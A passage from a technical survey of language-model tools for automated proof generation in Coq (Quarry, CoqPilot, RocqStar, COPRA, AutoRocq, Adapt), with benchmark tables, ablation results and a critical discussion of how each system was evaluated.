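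The paper's main example is `max_deg_remove_node`, a lemma that also comes from coq-wigderson. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbors. Under the lemma, if nodes `v` and `x` both have the highest degree in a graph, `n`, and are not neighbors, then removing `x` leaves the highest degree at `n`. The human proof takes more than 25 tactics.

GPT-5.2 wrote eight proofs of this lemma, and Coq rejected them all. All eight had the right plan, which was to show that the new highest degree is at most `n` and also at least `n`. But each relied on between two and five lemmas that did not exist. PALM would look for existing lemmas with similar names. Quarry has the model state the missing lemmas, and then tries to prove them. For this theorem, the model's proposals included three lemmas:

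- `max_deg_remove_node_le`: removing a node cannot raise the highest degree. The new value is therefore at most `n`.
- `degree_remove_node_preserve`: a node keeps its degree when one removes another node that is not its neighbor. So `v` still has `n` neighbors after the removal of `x`.
- `max_deg_ge_degree`: the highest degree in a graph is at least the degree of any node in it. Since `v` still has degree `n`, the new value is also at least `n`.

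Together with a short script that combines them, such a set of lemmas forms a plan.

For each goal, Quarry first calls CoqHammer. If that fails, it asks the model for up to eight plans. It has Coq temporarily accept each plan's lemmas without proof, and checks that the script then proves the goal. It drops plans that fail this check or merely restate the goal as a lemma. Quarry then chooses one plan and treats each of its lemmas as a new goal, up to five levels deep. It does not go back to the other plans if a lemma is too hard.

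To make the choice, Quarry estimates how hard each lemma will be for CoqHammer. Running CoqHammer on every lemma would be more accurate, but each attempt can take 30 seconds. Quarry uses a weighted sum of 28 simple measurements instead, such as the length of the goal, the number of assumptions and the number of quantifiers. A plan is as hard as its hardest lemma:

difficulty(lemma) = sum of (weight × measurement) + constant

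score(plan) = highest difficulty among its lemmas

In the example, the chosen plan has four lemmas with difficulties of 0.12, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.51, so its score is 0.51. A rival plan scores 0.89 because one of its lemmas needs a complicated induction. The developers learned the weights from 200 goals in other CoqGym projects. They had Quarry try every plan for each goal, then adjusted the weights so that successful plans scored lower than failed ones.

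Quarry avoids plans with one very hard lemma because, as in Proverbot9001's search, the work of finding a proof grows much faster than the proof's length. A plan therefore saves the most work when its lemmas are all about equally easy.

The developers tested Quarry on CoqGym100, Wigderson100 and their 58 problems from Verus, the verification tool for Rust. Every tool that needs a language model used GPT-5.2, and each had ten minutes per theorem.

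| Version or tool | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | Verus problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarry | 55% | 52% | 16% |
| Quarry without ranking | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Quarry with one plan per goal | 38% | 35% | 7% |
| Quarry without CoqHammer, plus one CoqHammer call on the theorem | 49% | 40% | 9% |
| Quarry without CoqHammer | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| PALM | 48% | 39% | 3% |
| Cobblestone | 38% | 35% | 2% |
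| CoqHammer alone | 19% | 22% | 0% |

Much of the result again comes from CoqHammer, especially in Wigderson100, where Quarry proves fewer than half as many theorems without it. Calling CoqHammer on every lemma instead of only on the original theorem adds six percentage points in CoqGym100 and twelve in Wigderson100.

The difficulty estimate adds only three or four points. Asking for eight plans instead of one adds much more, raising the success rate in CoqGym100 from 38 to 51 percent even when Quarry takes the plans in their original order. Most of that gain probably comes from having more chances to pass Coq's check, which a single plan often fails.

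Most of the successful plans were simple. Quarry introduced an average of 1.7 lemmas for each theorem it proved, and CoqHammer could usually finish after one round of division. This agrees with Cobblestone's results, in which the first invocation produced most of the proofs.

Cobblestone did worse here than in its own study, where it proved 48 percent of CoqGym100 with the much older GPT-4. Quarry's developers attribute this to the ten-minute limit, which cuts off Cobblestone's repeated attempts. But Cobblestone's successful runs had taken less than four minutes on average. CoqHammer may also explain part of the drop, because its own score fell from 30 to 19 percent on CoqGym100 and from 27 to 22 percent on Wigderson100. All the tools in Quarry's tests ran under the same conditions, so those results are a better basis for comparison than figures from different studies.

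CoqHammer also limits Quarry, because CoqHammer often still can't prove a lemma that needs induction. When Cobblestone replaced CoqHammer for proving the individual lemmas, Quarry proved 126 of the 258 theorems instead of 116, though the time limit was also doubled to 20 minutes.

Another weakness is that Coq's check of a plan does not test whether the lemmas are true, so Quarry can use its whole budget on a false one. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the proof assistant Isabelle that combines a fine-tuned model with tools that repair the model's steps, discard goals that have counterexamples and call a hammer at the end. The paper reports that the system proved 77.6 percent of test theorems about the seL4 operating system, compared with 40.3 percent for the hammer alone.

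## CoqPilot and RocqStar: filling marked gaps in a proof file

Whereas PALM, Cobblestone and Quarry start from a theorem statement and divide the proof automatically, CoqPilot works on proofs that a person has already begun to divide. It is a Visual Studio Code extension written by researchers at JetBrains Research and Constructor University Bremen. A developer writes the parts of a proof that are clear and puts `admit` wherever an argument is missing, and CoqPilot looks for proofs to fill these gaps. The same group later built RocqStar, which combines a trained retriever for choosing example proofs with an agent that plans a proof before writing it.

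### How CoqPilot fills a hole

*CoqPilot, a plugin for LLM-based generation of proofs* (Kozyrev, Solovev and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Each hole is a goal with its own assumptions, so CoqPilot can restate it as a separate theorem. In the graph lemma `in_adj_exists`, for example, a developer might write the case split and leave both cases open. The hole for the second case would become:

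```
forall g i j, find j g = None -> In i empty ->
  exists v, None = Some v /\ In i v.
```

CoqPilot then proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the theorems in the open file that have complete proofs and gives them to the model as examples. If they do not all fit, it selects some by their distance from the hole or the similarity of their statements.
2. It asks a list of generators for candidate proofs. A generator can be a commercial model, a model on the user's own computer, or a fixed list of tactics. Users can add Tactician and CoqHammer to that list, because each has a tactic that starts it.
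3. It has Coq check the candidates, replaces `admit` with the first valid proof, and stops.
4. If no candidate works, it can return a failed proof to the model with Coq's error message and ask for a correction. The user sets the number of rounds.

According to the CoqPilot README, by Kozyrev, Solovev and Podkopaev, the default list contains the tactic `auto` and GPT-3.5. Users can run CoqPilot on one hole, selected text or the whole file.

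Cobblestone also marks unfinished parts of a proof with `admit`, but it inserts each `admit` where a generated script fails. In CoqPilot the developer chooses the holes, and CoqPilot does not change the tactics around them, so it cannot repair a case split that makes the proof impossible to finish.

### A test project close to compiler verification

The developers tested CoqPilot on IMM, a Coq project from their own lab about how concurrent programs use memory. On a multicore processor, one thread's writes may reach other threads in a different order from the program's. Programming languages and processors therefore have memory models, which define the outcomes that can occur. *Bridging the Gap between Programming Languages and Hardware Weak Memory Models* (Podkopaev, Lahav and Vafeiadis, 2018) proves that certain translations from language operations to processor instructions are correct,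 meaning that every outcome the processor permits for the translated program is one the language permits for the source. CompCert's semantic preservation theorem is the same kind of result.

IMM is an intermediate memory model between the languages and the processors. Direct proofs for four languages and five processors would take 20 results, but with IMM nine are enough. The Coq development has about 33,000 lines and covers processors such as POWER and ARM. The work also uncovered an error in a proposed translation to ARMv8. The translation needed an extra barrier instruction after each operation that reads and writes a location in one step.

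Podkopaev and colleagues call such results a major part of a compiler correctness proof. IMM is therefore much closer to compiler verification than most projects in CoqStoq, and it deals with concurrency, which Kan and colleagues found largely missing there. But it leaves out compiler optimizations, and many of its lemmas are facts about sets and orderings of memory events, which look quite different from CompCert's simulation proofs.

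### The experiment with 300 theorems

CoqPilot needs Coq 8.15 or later, which ruled out much of CoqGym. The developers chose Coq 8.19 and considered only IMM theorems whose human proofs have at most 20 tactics, which make up 83 percent of the project's proofs. They selected 300 of these theorems and divided them into three groups by proof length, with group sizes that match the distribution in the project.

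| Method | Attempts or time limit | Up to 4 tactics (131) | 5–8 tactics (98) | 9–20 tactics (71) | All 300 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `firstorder auto with *` | | 11% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 20 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 7 | 21% | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 | 29% | 17% | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 50% | 26% | 15% | 34% |
| All four models | 59 | 57% | 32% | 18% | 39% |
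| CoqHammer | 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 23% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Tactician | 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 45% | 23% | 10% | 29% |
| All methods | | 71% | 45% | 23% | 51% |

The baseline, `firstorder auto with *`, is a built-in Coq tactic for simple logical reasoning. CoqHammer and Tactician had 30 seconds for the shortest proofs, 60 for the middle group and 90 for the longest. The Claude model was probably Claude 2.1, which Kozyrev, Solovev and colleagues named in an earlier workshop abstract describing a pilot test with 45 theorems. Claude's score is hard to compare with the others because it had the fewest attempts.

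Most of the benefit of combining methods came from pairing language models with other kinds of prover, because the language models proved many of the same theorems. The three weaker models made up to 47 further attempts per theorem and added only five percentage points to GPT-4o's result. Tactician, CoqHammer and the built-in tactic added another 12 points, or about 35 theorems that none of the models had proved.

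The developers turned off error correction in this experiment because it used too many tokens. In a separate test on 50 theorems, two rounds of error correction with two candidates each added two proofs to those GPT-4o had already found. The test is too small to show much about error messages in general.

The examples in the input mattered far more. On 50 other IMM theorems, GPT-4o proved none without examples, 8 percent with one example theorem, and 32 percent with as many as would fit. The paper's conclusion contrasts 0 percent for plain GPT-4o with 34 percent for GPT-4o in CoqPilot, but these figures come from different sets of theorems. The zero is surprising, since GPT-4o proved some Verdi theorems without any context in Bayazıt and colleagues' test. It may be because IMM's proofs rely on tactics such as `ins` and `desf`, which are not part of standard Coq and which a model is unlikely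 to use without an example.

In *CoqPilot benchmarking framework*, Solovev, Khramov and colleagues later examined the choice of examples on 50 of the 300 theorems. GPT-4o proved 40 percent with an average of 42 examples, 28 percent with the seven nearest ones, and 38 percent with seven chosen by textual similarity. Seven well-chosen examples thus worked almost as well as an average of 42, at least in this small sample.

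### Training a retriever on proof similarity

RocqStar's retriever is designed to improve that selection. CoqPilot's similarity rule assumes that theorems with similar statements have similar proofs. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on all 1,855,701 pairs among 1,927 IMM theorems. The correlation between statement similarity, measured with BM25, and proof distance was −0.154. Theorems with more similar statements had slightly closer proofs, as expected, but the relationship was very weak.

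The full version of *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov et al., 2025) gives an example from IMM. The lemma `ext_sb_trans` states that an ordering of memory events is transitive, and `ext_sb_irr` states that no event comes before itself in that ordering. Their statements share only the name of the ordering, but their proofs are much alike. Both proofs unfold the definition of the ordering, introduce the variables and assumptions, then use `destruct` to consider the possible forms of each event and simplify the resulting cases with `ins`, `desf` and `splits`. They differ mainly at the end, where the first rewrites with an assumption and the second uses `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic.

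A model proving one of these lemmas would benefit from seeing the other, but a search for similar statements would probably miss it.

The retriever needs a measure of how similar two proofs are. The researchers combine two distances:

distance = 0.7 × edit distance + 0.3 × (1 − shared tactics / all distinct tactics)

The edit distance is the total weight of the edits that turn one list of tactics into the other, divided by the length of the longer proof. Adding or deleting a tactic counts as 1, and replacing one counts as less if the two tactics are written similarly. The researchers also add a tiny amount of random noise.

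Suppose two proofs have four tactics each and differ only in their last tactics, which have nothing in common. The edit distance is 1/4. The proofs share three of five distinct tactics, so the total distance is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.295. If they shared only two tactics in the same positions, the total distance would be 0.55, and if they shared only one, it would be about 0.78.

These distances determine the training examples. A pair below 0.3 is positive, so its statements should have similar embeddings, and a pair above 0.65 is negative. Pairs between 0.45 and 0.65 count as negative 30 percent of the time, which gives the network some harder cases to learn from. The researchers then fine-tune CodeBERT, the network that worked poorly in Rango without such training. For a statement *s* with a positive partner *p* and 100 negatives *n*, training minimizes:

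loss(s) = −log [ e^(cos(s,p)/T) / (e^(cos(s,p)/T) + sum over n of e^(cos(s,n)/T)) ]

Here cos is the similarity of two embeddings, and *T* is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the network gives the partner and the 100 negatives the same similarity, the fraction is 1/101 and the loss is about 4.6. The loss approaches zero as the partner becomes much closer than all the negatives. The network receives only statements as input, so it must learn which features of a statement predict its proof.

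To get enough data, the group wrote BigRocq, a tool that turns the intermediate goals of a proof into separate theorems. In a proof that `n = 0` or `n <> 0`, for example, each case of the split becomes a small theorem with its own proof. This roughly quadrupled the data, to 76,524 statements from CompCert, IMM and two related memory-model projects. The researchers excluded the test theorems, but the retriever learned from other proofs in IMM, the project they tested it on, so its results could be worse on an unfamiliar project.

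### What the 28 percent gain means

The researchers compared three ways to choose seven examples from the same file: Jaccard similarity, ModernBERT and RocqStar. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two statements share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. ModernBERT is a language encoder, which the researchers did not train on proofs. Each model had 12 attempts per theorem, and the figures are averages of three runs. The last row is the average of the published group averages, weighted by group size.

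| Human proof length | GPT-4o, Jaccard | GPT-4o, ModernBERT | GPT-4o, RocqStar | Claude 3.5, Jaccard | Claude 3.5, ModernBERT | Claude 3.5, RocqStar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 4 tactics | 48% | 44% | 51% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| 5–8 tactics | 18% | 21% | 25% | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| 9–20 tactics | 11% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| All 300 | 29% | 28% | 34% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Kozyrev and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 28 percent, which matches Claude's improvement in the middle group, from 28 to 36 percent. GPT-4o's relative gain in that group was larger, but over all 300 theorems the retriever improved the two models' results by only about 13 to 15 percent, or four to five percentage points. Results varied by three to five points between runs, so the difference in any one group is uncertain. But RocqStar did best in all six comparisons, so a real improvement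 is likely.

This result adds to ProofFusion's finding that training helps CodeBERT, because it counts completed proofs instead of matching tactics. The result does not show that RocqStar would beat Rango's retriever. Rango compares proof states, so it could find a useful proof even when the two theorem statements differ. The paper incorrectly says that Rango also selects proofs by the similarity of theorem statements.

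Better example selection also seems to do more to shorten prompts than to raise the best possible result. With RocqStar's seven examples, GPT-4o proved 34 percent of the theorems, the same as in the original CoqPilot experiment, which used an average of 52 examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 43 percent with the seven, but 51 percent in CoqPilot's standard test. Twelve attempts cost about 12 cents with seven examples and 25 cents in the standard test, which probably used longer inputs.

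### The agent's debate and criticism

The RocqStar agent adds planning and repeated interaction with Coq. To make a plan, one model proposes a proof strategy and defends it while another criticizes it. After two rounds, a third model reads the debate and writes the plan. The agent repeats this process to produce four plans, has a model score them, and keeps the best two.

An executor model then tries to carry out one plan, using up to 20 tool calls. It can look up definitions, search for lemmas, retrieve similar proofs and submit a proof to Coq. When a proof fails, the checking tool returns the error, the part of the script before the error, and the remaining goals. After five failed proofs in a row, a critic model compares the attempt with the plan. The agent also retrieves proofs of theorems similar to the remaining goal, and another model revises the plan. If the 20 calls don't produce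 a valid proof, the agent summarizes what went wrong and moves to the other plan.

The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning and execution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the critic. The table compares the agent with other methods on the same 300 theorems.

| Method | Up to 4 tactics | 5–8 tactics | 9–20 tactics | All 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RocqStar agent | 76% | 56% | 38% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 attempts | 73% | 41% | 27% | 51% |
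| OpenAI o1 | 66% | 31% | 8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 29% | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 26% | 15% | 34% |
| Tactician | 45% | 23% | 10% | 29% |
| Rango | 38% | 18% | 8% | 25% |
| Llemma 7B | 24% | 11% | 1% | 15% |

The agent made little difference to the shortest proofs, but it raised Claude's rate by 15 points in the middle group and 11 in the longest. It cost about $1.30 per theorem, compared with $0.25 for Claude's 12 attempts. Each additional proof therefore cost about $12. The researchers did not test Claude with five times as many attempts, so some of the agent's advantage may come from its larger budget.

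They measured the effect of each stage on 50 IMM theorems. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Version | Up to 4 tactics (22) | 5–8 tactics (16) | 9–20 tactics (12) | All 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full agent | 20 | 9 | 4 | 33 |
| Jaccard similarity instead of the trained retriever | 19 | 8 | 4 | 31 |
| No planning | 19 | 8 | 2 | 29 |
| One plan without debate | 19 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
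| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 19 | 6 | 1 | 26 |
| No criticism or replanning | 16 | 7 | 1 | 24 |

Criticism and replanning had the largest effect. Without them, the agent proved nine fewer theorems and did slightly worse than Claude alone. Planning without debate was no better than having no plan, while debate added five theorems. The paper reports that debate nearly doubles success on complex theorems, but the increase is from two theorems to four. The version without debate also made only one plan, so it may have had fewer chances to find a proof.

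The agent's results also vary from run to run. For one theorem in this set, the researchers collected 10 successful and 17 failed runs. They ran the main agent experiment only once because of its cost, so differences of two or three theorems in the ablation could easily be due to chance.

One of the paper's examples suggests why debate might help. The lemma `sub_IPROP` states that one set of memory events is contained in another. When asked for a plan in a single call, the model misread `G` and `G'` as grammars and `IPROP` as "improper symbols". In IMM, `G` is an execution graph, which records a program's memory events. The plan from the debate did not explain `IPROP` either, but it included instructions for the executor to look up the definitions and search for helper lemmas. The successful proof unfolds `IPROP` and rewrites with two such lemmas.

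In *RocqSmith*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that this structure matters. They tested agents with GPT-4.1 on 150 IMM theorems, 50 from each length group. The hand-written RocqStar agent proved 53 percent. A simple agent that chose one tool call after another proved 6 percent, or about 20 percent when it also wrote out its reasoning. They then tried to improve the simple agents automatically. Adding up to four records of successful proof attempts to the input raised the rate from 20 to 33 percent in one implementation and from 19 to 40 percent in another. More elaborate methods reached at most 43 percent.

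### Several generators or one better informed

In the 2024 experiment, four language models, Tactician, CoqHammer and a built-in tactic together proved 51 percent of the theorems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, later matched that figure alone, though it did not necessarily prove the same theorems. RocqStar's agent then added nine percentage points by giving Claude plans, search tools and feedback.

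Combining methods may still be useful. The agent's tools do not include CoqHammer or Tactician, which proved many theorems that the 2024 models missed, and neither paper tests them together with the newer system. Such a test would show whether CoqHammer and Tactician still find proofs that a model given better information misses. CoqPilot could run all of these methods in sequence, since it needs only one valid proof.

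The evidence for both systems comes almost entirely from IMM. *ProofCoder* (2026) lists five tools that AutoRocq, a later agent, was compared with, and neither CoqPilot nor RocqStar is among them. All the tests exclude human proofs longer than 20 tactics, and the models in the main experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

The models may also have seen IMM's proofs in training, because IMM has been public since 2018. Kozyrev and colleagues point out that the models received neither the theorem's name nor its original wording, and that the results changed considerably with different examples. The models therefore probably had not memorized every proof, but they may have remembered some.

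The experiments also test the provers on whole theorems, whereas CoqPilot's users want to fill holes in unfinished proofs. A hole may be easier than the full theorem because a person has already chosen the induction or case split, but it may also be the part that person could not prove. BigRocq can produce similar goals for testing by taking the proof state after the first few steps of a human proof, but neither paper reports success rates on them.

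## COPRA and AutoRocq: agents that question the prover

In most of the provers described so far, a fixed procedure determines each step. Rango retrieves proofs before every tactic, PALM applies the same repair rules to every script, and the language model only supplies the requested text. An agent lets the model choose some of the steps, such as whether to try another tactic, look up a definition or search for a lemma after a tactic fails. RocqStar's executor works this way once it has a plan. COPRA, an earlier system, gives the model Coq's error messages but little choice of action, while AutoRocq lets it decide at each step whether to search or continue the proof.

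### COPRA and its record of failures

Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) introduced COPRA in *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*. The agent works with Coq and Lean, another proof assistant, and uses GPT-4 Turbo without further training on proofs.

COPRA searches depth-first and gets one tactic from each model call. The prompt contains the current goals and assumptions, the tactics that led to them, the last error message, and a list of tactics that have failed at this proof state. If the new tactic causes an error or leaves a state at least as hard as an earlier one, COPRA adds it to the list. The rule about harder states comes from Proverbot9001. Otherwise, COPRA continues from the new state. After a set number of calls at one state, it backtracks to the previous one.

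In one of the paper's Lean examples, the model uses this information to prove that if `x` is even, then so is `x * x`. The assumption `h` is `x % 2 = 0`, where `%` gives the remainder, and the goal is `x * x % 2 = 0`. GPT-4 first tries to rewrite the goal with `h`, but Lean reports that `x % 2` does not occur in the goal. GPT-4 then applies a lemma that does not fit, and Lean reports that error too. On the third call, GPT-4 rewrites with a lemma about remainders of products, which changes the goal to `(x % 2) * (x % 2) % 2 = 0`. Rewriting with `h` now works. COPRA can try this tactic again because it keeps a separate list of failures for each proof state.

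### How the 118 CompCert theorems were chosen

Thakur and colleagues allowed COPRA 60 model calls and ten minutes for each theorem. COPRA first searched without retrieved lemmas. If that search ended early without a proof, it started again with the remaining calls, using lemmas that BM25 had selected from CompCert's training files. COPRA proved 57 of 118 CompCert theorems (48.3 percent) this way. GPT-4 proved 36 when it wrote a whole proof in one attempt, and GPT-3.5 proved 10.

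To save money, Thakur and colleagues used only 118 of the 501 CompCert theorems in Proverbot9001's test set. They included all 98 theorems that they count as proved by Proverbot9001, one more than the Proverbot9001 paper reports, and chose the other 20 at random from the rest. The 118 are therefore not a random sample of CompCert, since Proverbot9001, an older and much weaker prover, had already proved 83 percent of them.

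COPRA's 48.3 percent should not be compared with Proverbot9001's 19.4 percent, because 98 of these 118 theorems were selected from those Proverbot9001 can prove. Thakur and colleagues compare the two tools at equal numbers of model queries, where COPRA did slightly better. The result shows that GPT-4 needs fewer guesses than a small network. It is little evidence of how many of CompCert's theorems COPRA could prove, especially since the paper gives only a combined total for the 98 selected theorems and the 20 random ones.

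The best evidence that feedback helps comes from COPRA's main test, a set of 244 competition mathematics problems in Lean. GPT-4 proved 33 of them with one attempt at each whole proof, and 39 with as many attempts as COPRA made model calls. COPRA proved 65 without retrieval, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. Backtracking also contributed little, since COPRA still proved 60 without it. Retrieved lemmas raised the total from 65 to 71.

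### AutoRocq's choice between searching and acting

COPRA's model cannot request a lemma, because the program does all the retrieval. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, an agent developed at the National University of Singapore whose model can. At each step, the model either writes a tactic or sends Coq one of five query commands, which Coq developers also use when they work by hand.

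| Command | What Coq returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `Search` | Statements that match a pattern | `Search (Z.abs _ <= _)` |
| `Print` | The full definition of a name | `Print is_sint32` |
| `Locate` | Where a name is defined | `Locate to_sint64` |
| `About` | The type of a name and a summary | `About Z.abs` |
| `Check` | The type of an expression | `Check why_decidable_eq` |

AutoRocq uses `Search` more than any other command. An underscore in a pattern stands for any expression, so the example in the table finds every lemma that puts an upper bound on an absolute value. Rango's retriever, which matches identifiers, would probably miss such a lemma if the goal did not mention absolute values. With `Search`, the model can find a lemma suited to the argument it is attempting, but only if it produces a pattern that matches the lemma.

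AutoRocq's prompt also includes the proof so far, represented as a tree. Each node is a goal, and each tactic connects a goal to the subgoals it leaves. For the graph lemma `in_adj_exists`, the tree after the case split and the proof of the first case would look roughly like this:

```
in_adj_exists
  intros, unfold adj, destruct find
    find j g = Some n     proved
    find j g = None       open, current goal
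```

A plain list of open goals would contain only the last line. The tree also shows the model which case it is working on and how the proof got there.

When a tactic fails, AutoRocq returns Coq's error message to the model and requests a correction. If the error persists after three failures, AutoRocq assumes that some fact is missing and has the model write a query instead. The model therefore does not always choose whether to query or try another tactic.

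AutoRocq also saves every successful proof step, with the goals before and after it, and can include these records in later prompts. Its chance of proving a theorem may therefore depend on which theorems it has already proved.

### How Frama-C turns C code into Coq theorems

Tu and colleagues generated new theorems from C code to test AutoRocq on ordinary programs. They used Frama-C, a set of tools for analyzing C programs. A person or another program first annotates the code with statements that should be true at certain points. Frama-C then calculates the proof obligations, which are the logical statements that must hold for the annotations to be correct.

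The following invented example counts to ten:

```
int i = 0;
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= 10; */
while (i < 10) { i = i + 1; }
/*@ assert i == 10; */
```

The loop invariant is a condition that must hold before the loop starts and after every turn. Frama-C's WP plug-in, named after the "weakest precondition" method, works backward from each annotation. For `i <= 10` to hold after the assignment `i = i + 1`, for example, `i + 1 <= 10` must hold before it. The program leads to four main obligations, shown here in simplified form:

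```
Start of the loop:  0 <= 0 <= 10
Each turn:          0 <= i <= 10 -> i < 10 -> 0 <= i + 1 <= 10
After the loop:     0 <= i <= 10 -> ~ (i < 10) -> i = 10
No overflow:        0 <= i <= 10 -> i < 10 -> i + 1 <= 2147483647
```

The number in the last line is the largest that a 32-bit signed integer can hold. Coq could prove all four lines automatically, but arrays, multiplication and nested loops make such obligations much harder.

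The programs came from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. Tu and colleagues chose 131 programs without threads, averaging 43 lines. Frama-C cannot generate loop invariants, so they had a language model propose them and used another plug-in to look for counterexamples. This produced 641 Coq lemmas, of which 285 concern loop invariants, 203 the absence of overflow, and 153 the correctness of the programs' results.

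AutoRocq proved 30.9 percent of the 641 lemmas. Some of the lemmas may be false, because a failed search for counterexamples does not prove that an invariant is correct. Nobody knows, then, the highest possible success rate. The share of fully verified programs could be well below 30.9 percent, because each program produced about five lemmas on average and is verified only once all its obligations have proofs.

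### Program obligations and CompCert lemmas

A typical CompCert lemma describes every program the compiler might receive, so its proof often needs induction over programs or their executions. An SV-COMP lemma describes a single program whose loop invariant already contains the inductive argument, so the proof only has to deal with one iteration of the loop. That proof is mostly arithmetic, case analysis and facts about arrays.

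CompCert's developers also wrote lemmas that build on one another, with meaningful names and similar proofs nearby. Frama-C names its theorems `wp_goal` and its variables `i`, `i1` and `x`, and it adds assumptions whether or not the proof needs them. A prover that borrows from neighboring proofs finds few useful examples among Frama-C's theorems, while one that can search Coq's arithmetic libraries has an advantage.

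Tu and colleagues argue that the generated lemmas are more complex than those in existing datasets. They found that 48 percent have more than 100 terms (variables, operators and quantifiers) and 52 percent have more than seven assumptions, while less than 1 percent of the comparison lemmas exceed either threshold. But the comparison lemmas come from seven CoqGym projects, mostly mathematics and small algorithms, and do not include CompCert. A long statement can also have a short proof if most of its assumptions are irrelevant.

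Finished proofs also guarantee different things. CompCert defines both the compiler and the meaning of C inside Coq, so the kernel checks the whole argument that connects them. Frama-C's translation of C into proof obligations happens outside Coq, so anyone who relies on the result must also trust it.

### A proof with 48 failed tactics

The main example in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* is an SV-COMP obligation about two integers and a square. Without some of Coq's type notation, it reads:

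```
Theorem wp_goal : forall i i1 : Z,
  let x := i1 * i1 in
  -9 <= i1 -> -9 <= i -> i <= 9 -> i1 <= 10 -> i <= 10 ->
  -2147483648 <= x -> 100 <= x -> x <= 2147483647 ->
  is_sint32 i1 -> is_sint32 i -> i1 = 10.
```

Only three of the ten assumptions matter. The number `i1` lies between −9 and 10, and its square is at least 100. Every integer from −9 to 9 has a square of at most 81, so `i1` must be 10.

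AutoRocq found a proof by considering the possible values of `i1`. Its search for `Z.abs _ <= _` returned `Z.abs_le`, a library lemma that the absolute value of `n` is at most `m` exactly when `n` lies between `-m` and `m`. A second search, for `_ * _ <= _ * _`, returned `Z.square_le_mono_nonneg`, a lemma that `n * n <= m * m` whenever `0 <= n <= m`. Together, they make it possible to rule out every value from −9 to 9.

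AutoRocq tried 59 tactics on this proof and Coq rejected 48 of them, but the proof still took only 156.7 seconds. The case shows why rejected tactics need not slow a prover much when each one returns an error message and leaves the rest of the proof intact. Rango would have started again from the theorem statement after each error.

For comparison, Tu and colleagues asked a verification expert with one year of practical Coq experience to prove the same theorem, which took the expert 20 minutes. The expert wrote two helper lemmas about squares, one for nonnegative and one for negative numbers, whereas AutoRocq found what it needed in the library. One theorem and one person are too few to estimate how much time the tool would save in general.

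*ProofCoder*, which describes a later agent, gives an example in which AutoRocq had all the information it needed but failed to use it. In another SV-COMP obligation, AutoRocq had to show that an array element fits in a 32-bit integer. It split the proof into the right two cases and solved the first. For the second, it only needed to unfold `is_sint32` in an assumption it already had. According to *ProofCoder*, AutoRocq retrieved the definition with `Print`, but then tried to rewrite the element's address until it ran out of tokens.

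### What each part of AutoRocq adds

Tu and colleagues tested six altered versions of AutoRocq on 70 randomly chosen SV-COMP lemmas. All used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which makes the model's answers as repeatable as possible. The paper reports the full system's improvement over each version as a percentage, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Version | Lemmas proved | Success rate |
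|---|---:|---:|
| Full AutoRocq | 31 | 44.3% |
| No records of earlier successes | 29 | 41.4% |
| Plain text instead of the proof tree | 28 | 40.0% |
| No error feedback | 27 | 38.6% |
| Search after five errors instead of three | 27 | 38.6% |
| Search after one error instead of three | 26 | 37.1% |
| No searches | 21 | 30.0% |

Removing search made the largest difference, with AutoRocq proving ten fewer lemmas. Each of the other changes reduced the total by between two and five, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 70. These numbers clearly support only the usefulness of search, although Tu and colleagues conclude that every part is useful. AutoRocq lost just four lemmas without error feedback, which is surprising given how many errors it made in the example. Perhaps it can often recover by trying something else, even when it does not see why the last tactic failed.

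The sample appears easier than the full set, on which AutoRocq's success rate was 13 percentage points lower. Tu and colleagues put the average cost at $1.22 per lemma, before model providers' discounts for repeated input. AutoRocq stops when it reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of attempts. Its successful SV-COMP proofs took 21.3 seconds on average.

To check whether the model alone could explain the results, the researchers also replaced Rango's fine-tuned model with GPT-4.1. This version proved only 8 of the 70 lemmas, which they take as strong evidence that AutoRocq's success comes from the agent's design. The test does show that GPT-4.1 is not enough by itself, but it put Rango at a disadvantage, because Rango's search relies on a model trained to write exactly one suitable tactic from Rango's particular input.

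AutoRocq had more trouble with real systems code. It proved 12 of 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions such as `memmove`, which copies a block of memory, and `strcpy`, which copies a string. When it could call CoqHammer once at each proof state, after the first failed tactic, it proved 18.

### Adapt: a choice of repair strategies

AutoRocq's model makes its choices between single tactics. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection*, apply the idea to whole proofs. Their system, Adapt, comes largely from the Purdue group that built PALM. It generates a complete script, and if Coq rejects it, a language model reads the error and chooses one of three strategies:

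- lemma discovery, which proposes new helper lemmas and tries to prove them;
- context enrichment, which searches the project for lemmas and definitions using keywords from the model;
- regeneration, which corrects the proof or writes a different one.

In one example, the theorem states that a function for comparing numbers returns `true` whenever `n <= m`. The proof needs the lemma that `n + 1 <= m + 1` implies `n <= m`, but the file contains only the reverse implication. No search can find the missing lemma, so the right choice is lemma discovery, and the model can adapt the existing lemma.

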